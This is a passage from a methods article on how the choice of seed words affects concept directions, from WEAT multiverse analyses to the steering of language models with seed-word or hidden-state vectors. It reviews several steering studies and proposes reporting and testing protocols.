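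Including too many similar analyses causes the opposite problem. Linde and colleagues imagine computing the mean of a billion observations a million times, each time leaving out a single value near the mean. The results would agree almost perfectly but show nothing about robustness. It is easy to make this mistake by accident with seed lists. If the researcher added ten versions of her list of nouns, each with one word missing, she would have 84 results, and about 81 of them would be positive. The share with the same sign would rise from 88% to 96% without any new evidence.

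### Disputes over what to include

Researchers may disagree about which options belong in a multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that ran specification curves on the same three datasets about teenagers' well-being and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any association was small. The other disputed some of the choices, looked at social media use among girls and found a substantial negative association. In *What a multiverse good for anyway?*, a blog post about the paper, Jessica Hullman sees no reason to expect that agreeing on a multiverse will be easier than agreeing on a single analysis.

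Preregistration prevents a researcher from dropping a list because of its result, but not from choosing lists she expects to agree. Linde and colleagues suggest a registered report, in which outside experts review the plan before anyone runs it and can reject options. For seed words, the researcher could also ask a likely critic for a list. If she publishes every row of the results, readers can remove any option they reject and recompute the summary, as the second column of the variance table does for the relatives.

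### Specifications are not independent samples

All 24 results come from the same newspaper and the same target words, and each list appears six times. The 21 positive results are therefore weaker statistical evidence than 21 heads in 24 independent coin tosses, where the chance of 21 or more heads is about one in 7,200. Short and colleagues warn against analysing specifications as independent samples, because this tests the same variation repeatedly and produces too many false positives.

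For the same reason, the share of positive results is not the probability that the association is positive. Rohrer and colleagues discuss an alternative, which is to treat any result that occurs as possible, however rare. This is logically safer, but it requires justifying every specification, and they admit that most readers and authors find it unattractive.

Statisticians are developing formal tests for whole multiverses. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) lists weighting schemes and model averaging, tests that control for the number of specifications, and Bayesian methods that filter out poor models step by step. A test described by Short and colleagues compares the median of all the results with what would be expected if no specification had a real effect. A researcher could adapt it to the WEAT as follows:

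1. Shuffle the labels "science" and "arts" among the target words.
2. Run all 24 specifications with the same shuffled labels and record their median.
3. Repeat many times and count how often the shuffled median is at least as large as the real one.

Using the same shuffle for all 24 specifications preserves their dependence on one another. This is still a permutation test of the target words, so it can show that the median association is larger than chance would produce with these lists, but not what other lists would give.

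Generalising to other seed lists requires a model that treats the lists as a sample. Rohrer and colleagues think that multiverse analysis ultimately leads to a multilevel model, like the hierarchical one that Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak use. For a concept direction, the levels would be words within lists and lists within the concept. CEAT, a variant of the WEAT for language models, is a precedent. According to *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), it treats the context around each word as a random effect, meaning a random draw from a larger population of contexts. Seed lists could be treated the same way. The obstacle is the small number of lists, since adding scoring rules or embeddings does not make an estimate of the variation between four lists more precise.

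### The least a measurement paper should report

A full multiverse is often unnecessary. Linde and colleagues recommend a small set of the most important combinations over an exhaustive one, and with static embeddings even 24 combinations take little computing time once the vectors exist. A paper that draws conclusions from a concept direction should report at least:

- the definition of the concept and every seed, with the provenance record and a note of the seeds missing from each embedding
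- the main result with at least two other defensible lists, from different kinds of source where they exist
- an interval from resampling seeds or pairs, with the procedure, the number of words in each draw and the population that it assumes
- the seed whose removal changes the result most, and by how much
- the median, the range and the share of results with the same sign, along with the number of separate lists and corpora behind them
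- the variance due to each choice, if the paper varies more than one
- the combinations that failed or that the researcher excluded, with reasons, and which of these decisions came after she saw the results
- a file with the result of every specification

A control list of neutral words is also worth adding. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak criticise an earlier study that tried to reduce an average cosine of about 0.14 between religious words and stereotypes. The study had not measured the cosine between religious words and neutral words, so nobody could tell whether 0.14 was unusual.

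For the invented newspaper study, this summary would be enough: "Science was closer to the male pole than the arts were in 21 of 24 specifications (median effect size 0.48, range −0.10 to 0.70). The specifications combined four seed lists, three scoring rules and two embeddings of one newspaper. The choice of list accounted for 85% of the variance, almost entirely because the list of words for relatives showed no association. Without that list, which we had planned to include, all 18 results were positive (median 0.55, range 0.23 to 0.70)."

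## Seed-word averages used to steer language models

When an engineer steers a language model with a seed-word direction, a poor choice of seeds affects what the model writes. All the earlier tests still apply to the direction itself, but they don't measure how much a difference between two seed lists changes the text. That depends on the layer where the engineer adds the direction and on what the later layers do with it.

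### Adding a direction at the output

The effect is easiest to calculate at the very end of the model. Let $h$ be the final vector and $u_k$ the row of the unembedding matrix for token $k$, so that the token's score is $u_k\cdot h$. Adding a direction $v$ at strength $a$ changes the score to

$$u_k\cdot(h+a\,v)=u_k\cdot h+a\,(v\cdot u_k).$$

Each token's score therefore changes by $a$ times the dot product of $v$ with that token's row, regardless of the text. The model converts scores to probabilities with exponentials, so the odds of token $k$ against token $j$ change by a factor of $e^{a\,v\cdot(u_k-u_j)}$.

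Now suppose that $v$ is a difference of pole means built from rows of the same matrix, with $n$ seeds at the positive pole. For one of those seeds,

$$v\cdot u_i=\frac{\lVert u_i\rVert^2}{n}+\frac1n\sum_{j\ne i}u_j\cdot u_i-\bar u^{-}\cdot u_i .$$

The first term is the seed's own contribution to its score, which is unrelated to the concept. With rows of length 1, this term is 0.2 for five seeds and 0.02 for 50. Short lists therefore raise the scores of their own words, and they lower the scores of the words at the opposite pole in the same way.

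The earlier illustration shows how much this matters. It assumed an average cosine of 0.2 between seeds of the same pole and 0.1 between seeds of opposite poles. The table compares a seed word with an equally pleasant word that the researcher left out. In the last column, $v$ is scaled to length 1 and the steering strength is 10.

| Seeds per pole | Seed's own contribution | Score change per unit of strength, listed word | Same, unlisted word | Change in odds of listed against unlisted |
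|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 9.2 times |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 3.8 times |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.9 times |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.4 times |

With five seeds, much of the apparent gain in pleasantness could come from the model repeating seed words such as "love" and "rainbow", which a sentiment classifier would count as a success. Scaling $v$ to length 1 doesn't fix this, because it raises each seed's own contribution to 0.28 for five seeds and 0.04 for 50.

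Each seed word's contribution to its own score depends on the squared length of its row, so if one seed's row is twice as long as the others, its own score increases four times as much. In models where rare tokens have longer rows, the rarest seed word will appear most often in the output.

The formula is exact only if the engineer adds $v$ after the model's last normalisation step, which rescales the final vector and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If the engineer adds $v$ before that step, the relevant row is $u_k$ with those weights applied, and the rescaling makes each further increase in $a$ have a smaller effect.

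### Directions from a table in the middle of the model

Most engineers steer in a middle layer, where the formula covers only part of the effect. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so some of $v$ reaches the unembedding matrix unchanged and raises the seeds' scores as before. The later layers also respond to $v$, and steering in a middle layer relies mainly on that response. Training fits the rows of the unembedding matrix to score the final vector, and the rows of the embedding table to serve as input to the first layer. It doesn't require a middle layer to represent pleasantness along the same direction as either set of rows.

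*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* compares steering vectors, built from activations to make a model choose one software tool instead of another, with the differences between the unembedding rows for the tools' first tokens. Over 198 pairs of tools per model, the average cosine was between 0.12 and 0.24 for instruction-tuned models and between 0.07 and 0.12 for base models. Random directions had an average absolute cosine of about 0.013. The two kinds of direction are clearly related, but even at a cosine of 0.24, under 6% of the steering vector's squared length lies along the unembedding difference.

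A direction from the embedding table does steer the model when an engineer adds it to a word's row in that table. Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) shifted the row of a single word, such as "winter", along one of their antonym axes by 35% of the row's length, then restored the original length. The model's answer to whether winter was more kind or more cruel depended on which axis they used.

Words taken out of context may also suit some concepts better than others. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) projected a model's representations of 44,728 English words onto axes for valence and arousal. The correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The paper's explanation is that arousal depends on a situation, which a single word can't supply. This can't be the whole explanation, because Liu and colleagues got much higher correlations for arousal with axes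 built from single words in the unembedding matrix, though they used the axes to read emotions from a model and not to steer it. Single words do contain information about arousal, but an axis built from one part of a model may not detect it in another.

### Spillover onto other concepts

Two studies show how a model's behaviour changes when a concept direction partly aligns with a second concept. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved a word along one axis, the model's judgements on other axes also shifted, in proportion to the cosine between the axes. In the smallest Gemma-3 model, these side effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes.

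Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern with directions from middle-layer activations. Steering "piano" towards "beautiful", for instance, would also make the model more likely to call it soft. They added the direction only at the positions of the word being rated, not where the model produced its answer, which prevents the direction from simply raising the score of an answer word such as "soft".

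Neither study changed the antonym pairs behind an axis, but the proportionality suggests that doing so would change the spillover. If the axis built from one list of beauty pairs has a cosine of 0.1 with the soft–hard axis and the axis built from another has 0.3, the second should cause about three times as much spillover at the same strength, even if both shift the piano equally toward beautiful. Effect size also depends on the model. With the same rule for setting strength, steering effects were roughly a tenth as large in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model as in the 3-billion-parameter one.

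### Sentiment steering from lexicons

Laurent and colleagues published the largest experiment with word lists in November 2026. Their positive list contains every entry in the NRC-VAD lexicon with a valence above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their negative list contains every entry below 0.2. They compute the vectors from hidden states, not from the embedding table. They run the model on each entry separately and, at every layer, subtract the average activation for the negative entries from the average for the positive ones. They keep only the coordinates ("neurons") that helped a classifier tell the two lists apart, and add the resulting vector at the last token each time the model generates a new token.

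The study compared a direction from English entries with one from entries pooled across 11 languages, in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each model continued 1,000 neutral sentences per language, once steered toward positive sentiment and once toward negative. A continuation counted as a success if it was in the right language and GPT-4.1 judged that it had the target sentiment.

| Model and language of the text | English list | List in 11 languages |
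|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, English | 95.0% | 94.3% |
| Gemma-3, Basque | 54.7% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3, Hausa | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Llama-3.2, English | 66.4% | 65.8% |
| Qwen-3, Chinese | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| Qwen-3, Hausa | 1.8% | 2.1% |

Changing the list moved the success rate by at most 6 points in any language, whereas changing the model moved it by more than 50 in some. This is weak evidence that the choice of seed words matters little, because the lexicon's makers produced the other languages by machine translation and kept the English ratings, so the 11 lists have largely the same content. If the English list contains too many words about illness, for example, the Basque list will too.

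Factors other than the seed words also vary in this comparison. Laurent and colleagues tuned the steering strength separately for each list, settling on 0.5 for English and 0.75 or 1.0 for the pooled list. For each language, they report the best result from three choices of layers. To separate direction from length, they rescaled the English vector to match the pooled one and tested both on Hausa in Gemma-3. The pooled vector still produced the right sentiment more often (64.4% versus about 61.4%), a small but statistically significant difference. The difference in the full success rate was no longer significant.

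Like the WEAT's permutation test, their significance tests don't account for the choice of seed words. The unscaled comparison for Hausa gives a p-value of 0.006, but it treats 2,000 generated texts as the sample and the two word lists as fixed. The researchers also ran everything with a single random seed.

The directions from different languages were nearly parallel. English and Javanese, for example, had cosines of 0.91 to 0.98, depending on the model. However, selecting neurons cut the vectors' length to a tenth or less, from over 10,000 to about 500 in Gemma-3. If the cosines cover all neurons, as the lengths over 10,000 do, they mostly describe coordinates that steering didn't use. The similarity was much weaker among the neurons it did use. In the middle layer that the researchers examined in each model, at most 34% of the neurons selected for either list were selected for both.

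Vectors that long may also reflect something other than sentiment. Many language models give the first token of a text far larger activations than the rest. If that token is part of an entry, averaging over the entry's pieces dilutes it more in a three-piece word than in a one-piece word. If words in one list split more often than words in the other, the direction would then contain a large, meaningless component. Matching the two lists on the number of pieces per word would rule this out.

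### AutoLexSteer

*AutoLexSteer*, from September 2026, steers a model from one word towards another, such as from "treasury" to "bank". Its vectors also come from hidden states. The model reads a prompt asking it to guess a word from clues, and the clues for the two words share some items and differ in others:

| Word to guess | Shared clues | Distinguishing clues |
|---|---|---|
| bank | money, finance | teller, account |
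| treasury | money, finance | bonds, reserve |

The vector is the average difference in last-token activations across about 130 pairs of such lists. The shared clues serve the same purpose as matched seeds because their contribution largely cancels in the subtraction.

The researchers tested 15 target words by having Llama-3.1-8B complete sentences. A judge scored the shift towards the target from 0 to 2. The researchers measured damage by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable. As a baseline, they subtracted the source word's row in the embedding table from the target's, scaled the difference to the length of the clue-based vector, and added it in the same middle layer.

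| Sentence beginning | Score, clue lists | Score, embedding table | Rise in perplexity, clue lists | Rise in perplexity, embedding table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the target word | 1.28 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| Suits the source word | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.71 |
| Suits neither | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 1.42 |

The table-derived vector was weak, damaging and indiscriminate. The seed word "bank" is ambiguous, and its row in the table mixes both senses, while the clues point to only one. Given a sentence about the government moving public reserves, the clue-based vector produced a bank for safekeeping, while the table-derived vector produced the bank of a river.

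This is the most direct evidence that table directions fit middle layers badly, but the comparison somewhat favors the clue-based vector. That vector averages about 130 pairs of lists, while the baseline uses one word at each pole, the noisiest possible seed set. Testing a baseline with 50 words per pole, for a concept broad enough to have them, would show how much of the gap comes from the table itself.

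*AutoLexSteer* comes closer than the lexicon study to varying the seeds. Five source words for the same target, such as "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage" for "bank", gave vectors with pairwise cosines of only about 0.3 to 0.4 (angles of roughly 70 degrees). The vector built from "treasury" worked on sentences that would have ended in "treasury", but where the model would have written "lender" or "branch", it wrote some other related word.

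The quality of the clue lists mattered too. Removing the filter that excludes lists the model can't distinguish lowered the top score from 1.28 to 0.84. But the filter is meant to reject bad lists, so this drop doesn't measure how much scores vary among good ones.

The same procedure also steered behaviour. With "refusal" as the target and "comply", "explain" and "roleplay" as hand-picked source words, the refusal score rose from 0.46 to 1.66 for harmful requests and from 0.08 to 0.28 for harmless ones. How other source words, such as "obey" or "assist", would have changed these scores is unknown.

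### The missing experiment

| Study | Source of the vectors | Changes to the word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues (2025) | Embedding table | None |
| Kozlowski and Boutyline | Hidden states, four prompts per word | None |
| Laurent and colleagues | Hidden states of single entries | English against 11 languages |
| *AutoLexSteer* | Hidden states of clue prompts | One source word against five, and filters removed |
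| *LocUS* | Activations, with a subspace from the unembedding rows of about 140 words | Some lists edited by hand |

*LocUS* removed overly generic words by hand from about a third of the automatically chosen lists. Steering with both the edited and unedited lists would be an easy way to measure the effect of the editing.

A short literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that rebuilt a steering direction from many resampled or competing seed lists and compared the resulting text. One may exist, but for now it is unknown how much steering varies with the choice of seed words.

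Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well, so the angle between two directions can't alone show how differently they will steer a model.

The arithmetic of seed averages may explain this. In the earlier illustration, two directions built from ten seeds per pole have a cosine of 0.56 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.75 with $\Delta$, the difference between the full pools of words. At equal strength, both push the model equally far along $\Delta$. They differ in the component perpendicular to $\Delta$, which is specific to each seed list and about 0.66 times as long as the whole vector. Changing the seeds might therefore leave the intended effect almost intact and mainly alter the side effects,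 which a study that scores only sentiment would miss.

### A protocol for steering studies

To measure seed-set variance in steering, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several defensible lists and resample the seeds within each. Use words with the same token format throughout.
2. Fix the rule for strength before seeing any results, and apply it to every list.
3. Run every direction on the same prompts, several times each, along with the unsteered model.
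4. Score the text twice, once as written and once with the seed words masked.
5. Repeat everything with random lists that match the real ones in length and word frequency.
6. Report the result for each list, the spread, any sign reversals, the worst case and the loss of fluency.
7. Separate the variance due to seeds, prompts and sampling.

The rule for setting steering strength matters because shorter seed lists give longer directions. Kozlowski and Boutyline scale each direction to length 1 and multiply it by 0.33 times the length of the activation it modifies. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) instead picks, for each model, the greatest strength at which the text stays coherent and its valence visibly shifts. That is reasonable with one vector per model, but choosing a strength this way for each seed list would apply weak lists at greater strength and hide the variance the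 study is meant to measure. Testing every list at the same three or four strengths avoids this problem.

To mask the seed words, the researcher replaces them and their other forms with blanks before the judge sees the text. She should mask the words from all the lists in every output, including the unsteered ones, so that no list loses more words than another. Masked scores will understate the effect somewhat, because pleasant text tends to contain pleasant words. When the aim is to produce a particular word, as in *AutoLexSteer*, she should mask only the clue words.

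Random word lists are a stricter control than random vectors. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* draws its control vectors from a normal distribution, and such vectors may miss the directions a model responds to, as random directions did in the frequency experiment of Liu, Arora and colleagues. A direction built from random words reflects frequency, topic and the other properties of a word list, but not the concept. The probability that the real list would have a larger effect than all of 19 random lists by chance is one in 20.

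In the invented results below, a judge rates tone from −1 to 1, and each direction steers the model on 100 prompts, with five samples per prompt.

| Seed list | Change in tone | Change with seeds masked | Prompts that moved the wrong way | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hand-picked words per pole | 0.52 | 0.12 | 22% | 1.1 |
| WEAT lists, 25 per pole | 0.40 | 0.31 | 9% | 0.3 |
| Rating lexicon, 50 per pole | 0.36 | 0.32 | 8% | 0.2 |
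| Written by a language model, 25 per pole | 0.30 | 0.24 | 12% | 0.3 |
| 19 random lists, range | −0.09 to 0.06 | −0.08 to 0.05 | 41% to 58% | 0.2 to 0.9 |

The five-word list is the worst of the four real lists when the researcher masks the seeds, although it looks best when they are unmasked. All four real lists have a larger effect than any random list, and no average changes sign.

The masked results have a variance of about 0.0085 across the four lists. Some of it is noise from the prompts and from sampling. Let $\sigma_L^2$ be the variance due to the list, $\sigma_{LP}^2$ the variance in how a list's effect differs from prompt to prompt, and $\sigma_S^2$ the variance between repeated samples. With $P$ prompts and $R$ samples of each, the expected variance between the lists' averages is

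$$\sigma_L^2+\frac{\sigma_{LP}^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{PR}.$$

Differences in tone between the prompts cancel out because every list uses the same ones. If $\sigma_{LP}$ is 0.2 and $\sigma_S$ is 0.4, the last two terms add up to 0.0007, which leaves a variance of 0.0078 for the seeds, or a standard deviation of about 0.09. A paper that tested one list and based its error bar on prompts and samples would report a standard error of roughly 0.03. Using ten times as many prompts would shrink that error bar but would not change the standard deviation due to the seeds.

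*Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering between languages, nearly separates instability in the direction from instability in the output. It re-estimates its steering subspace on bootstrap samples, measures how far the subspace turns, and separately resamples the evaluation prompts. But it then merges the two results into one stability score, so readers can't tell whether the direction or the output was unstable. For a single direction, the subspace measure reduces to one minus the average sine of the angle. The sine is zero at both 0 and 180 degrees, so a direction that reversed completely would count as perfectly stable. A study of seed words should therefore report the signed cosine.

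### Averaging directions over several lists

*AutoLexSteer* averaged the vectors from its five source words for one concept and steered a language model with the result. The score on sentences that suit the target rose from 1.28 to 1.46. The average also worked to some extent on related words that were not used to build it, with a score of 0.59.

She should scale each direction to length 1 first, or the longest will dominate, and that may well be the one from the shortest list. The average of $K$ such directions with an average cosine of $\bar r$ between them has length

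$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\,\bar r}{K}}.$$

The average of five unit-length directions with a mean pairwise cosine of 0.35, as in *AutoLexSteer*, has a length of 0.69. An engineer who doesn't rescale it therefore steers about 30% more weakly than with a single direction, which can be mistaken for greater stability. Laurent and colleagues suggest that a similar shortening explains why their pooled vector could be used at higher strengths.

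Averaging makes sense if the directions differ only by the quirks of their seeds, but it hides a disagreement if the lists represent different concepts. For example, two lists for "pleasant" might be mostly about good manners and two mostly about good weather. If directions within each pair have a cosine of 0.9 and directions from different pairs are at right angles, the average cosine is 0.3. The average of the four directions again has a length of 0.69, so its length can't distinguish this case from five lists that all agree moderately. The full table of cosines shows the two groups.

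Steering with that average makes the model somewhat more polite and somewhat more cheerful, which might improve its tone noticeably, but a customer-service assistant needs only the politeness. The average can also hide a list that has no effect or makes the model worse on some prompts. Engineers should therefore test each list's direction alone before adding it to the average. They should report the average's results alongside those for each list and for the average with each list left out in turn.
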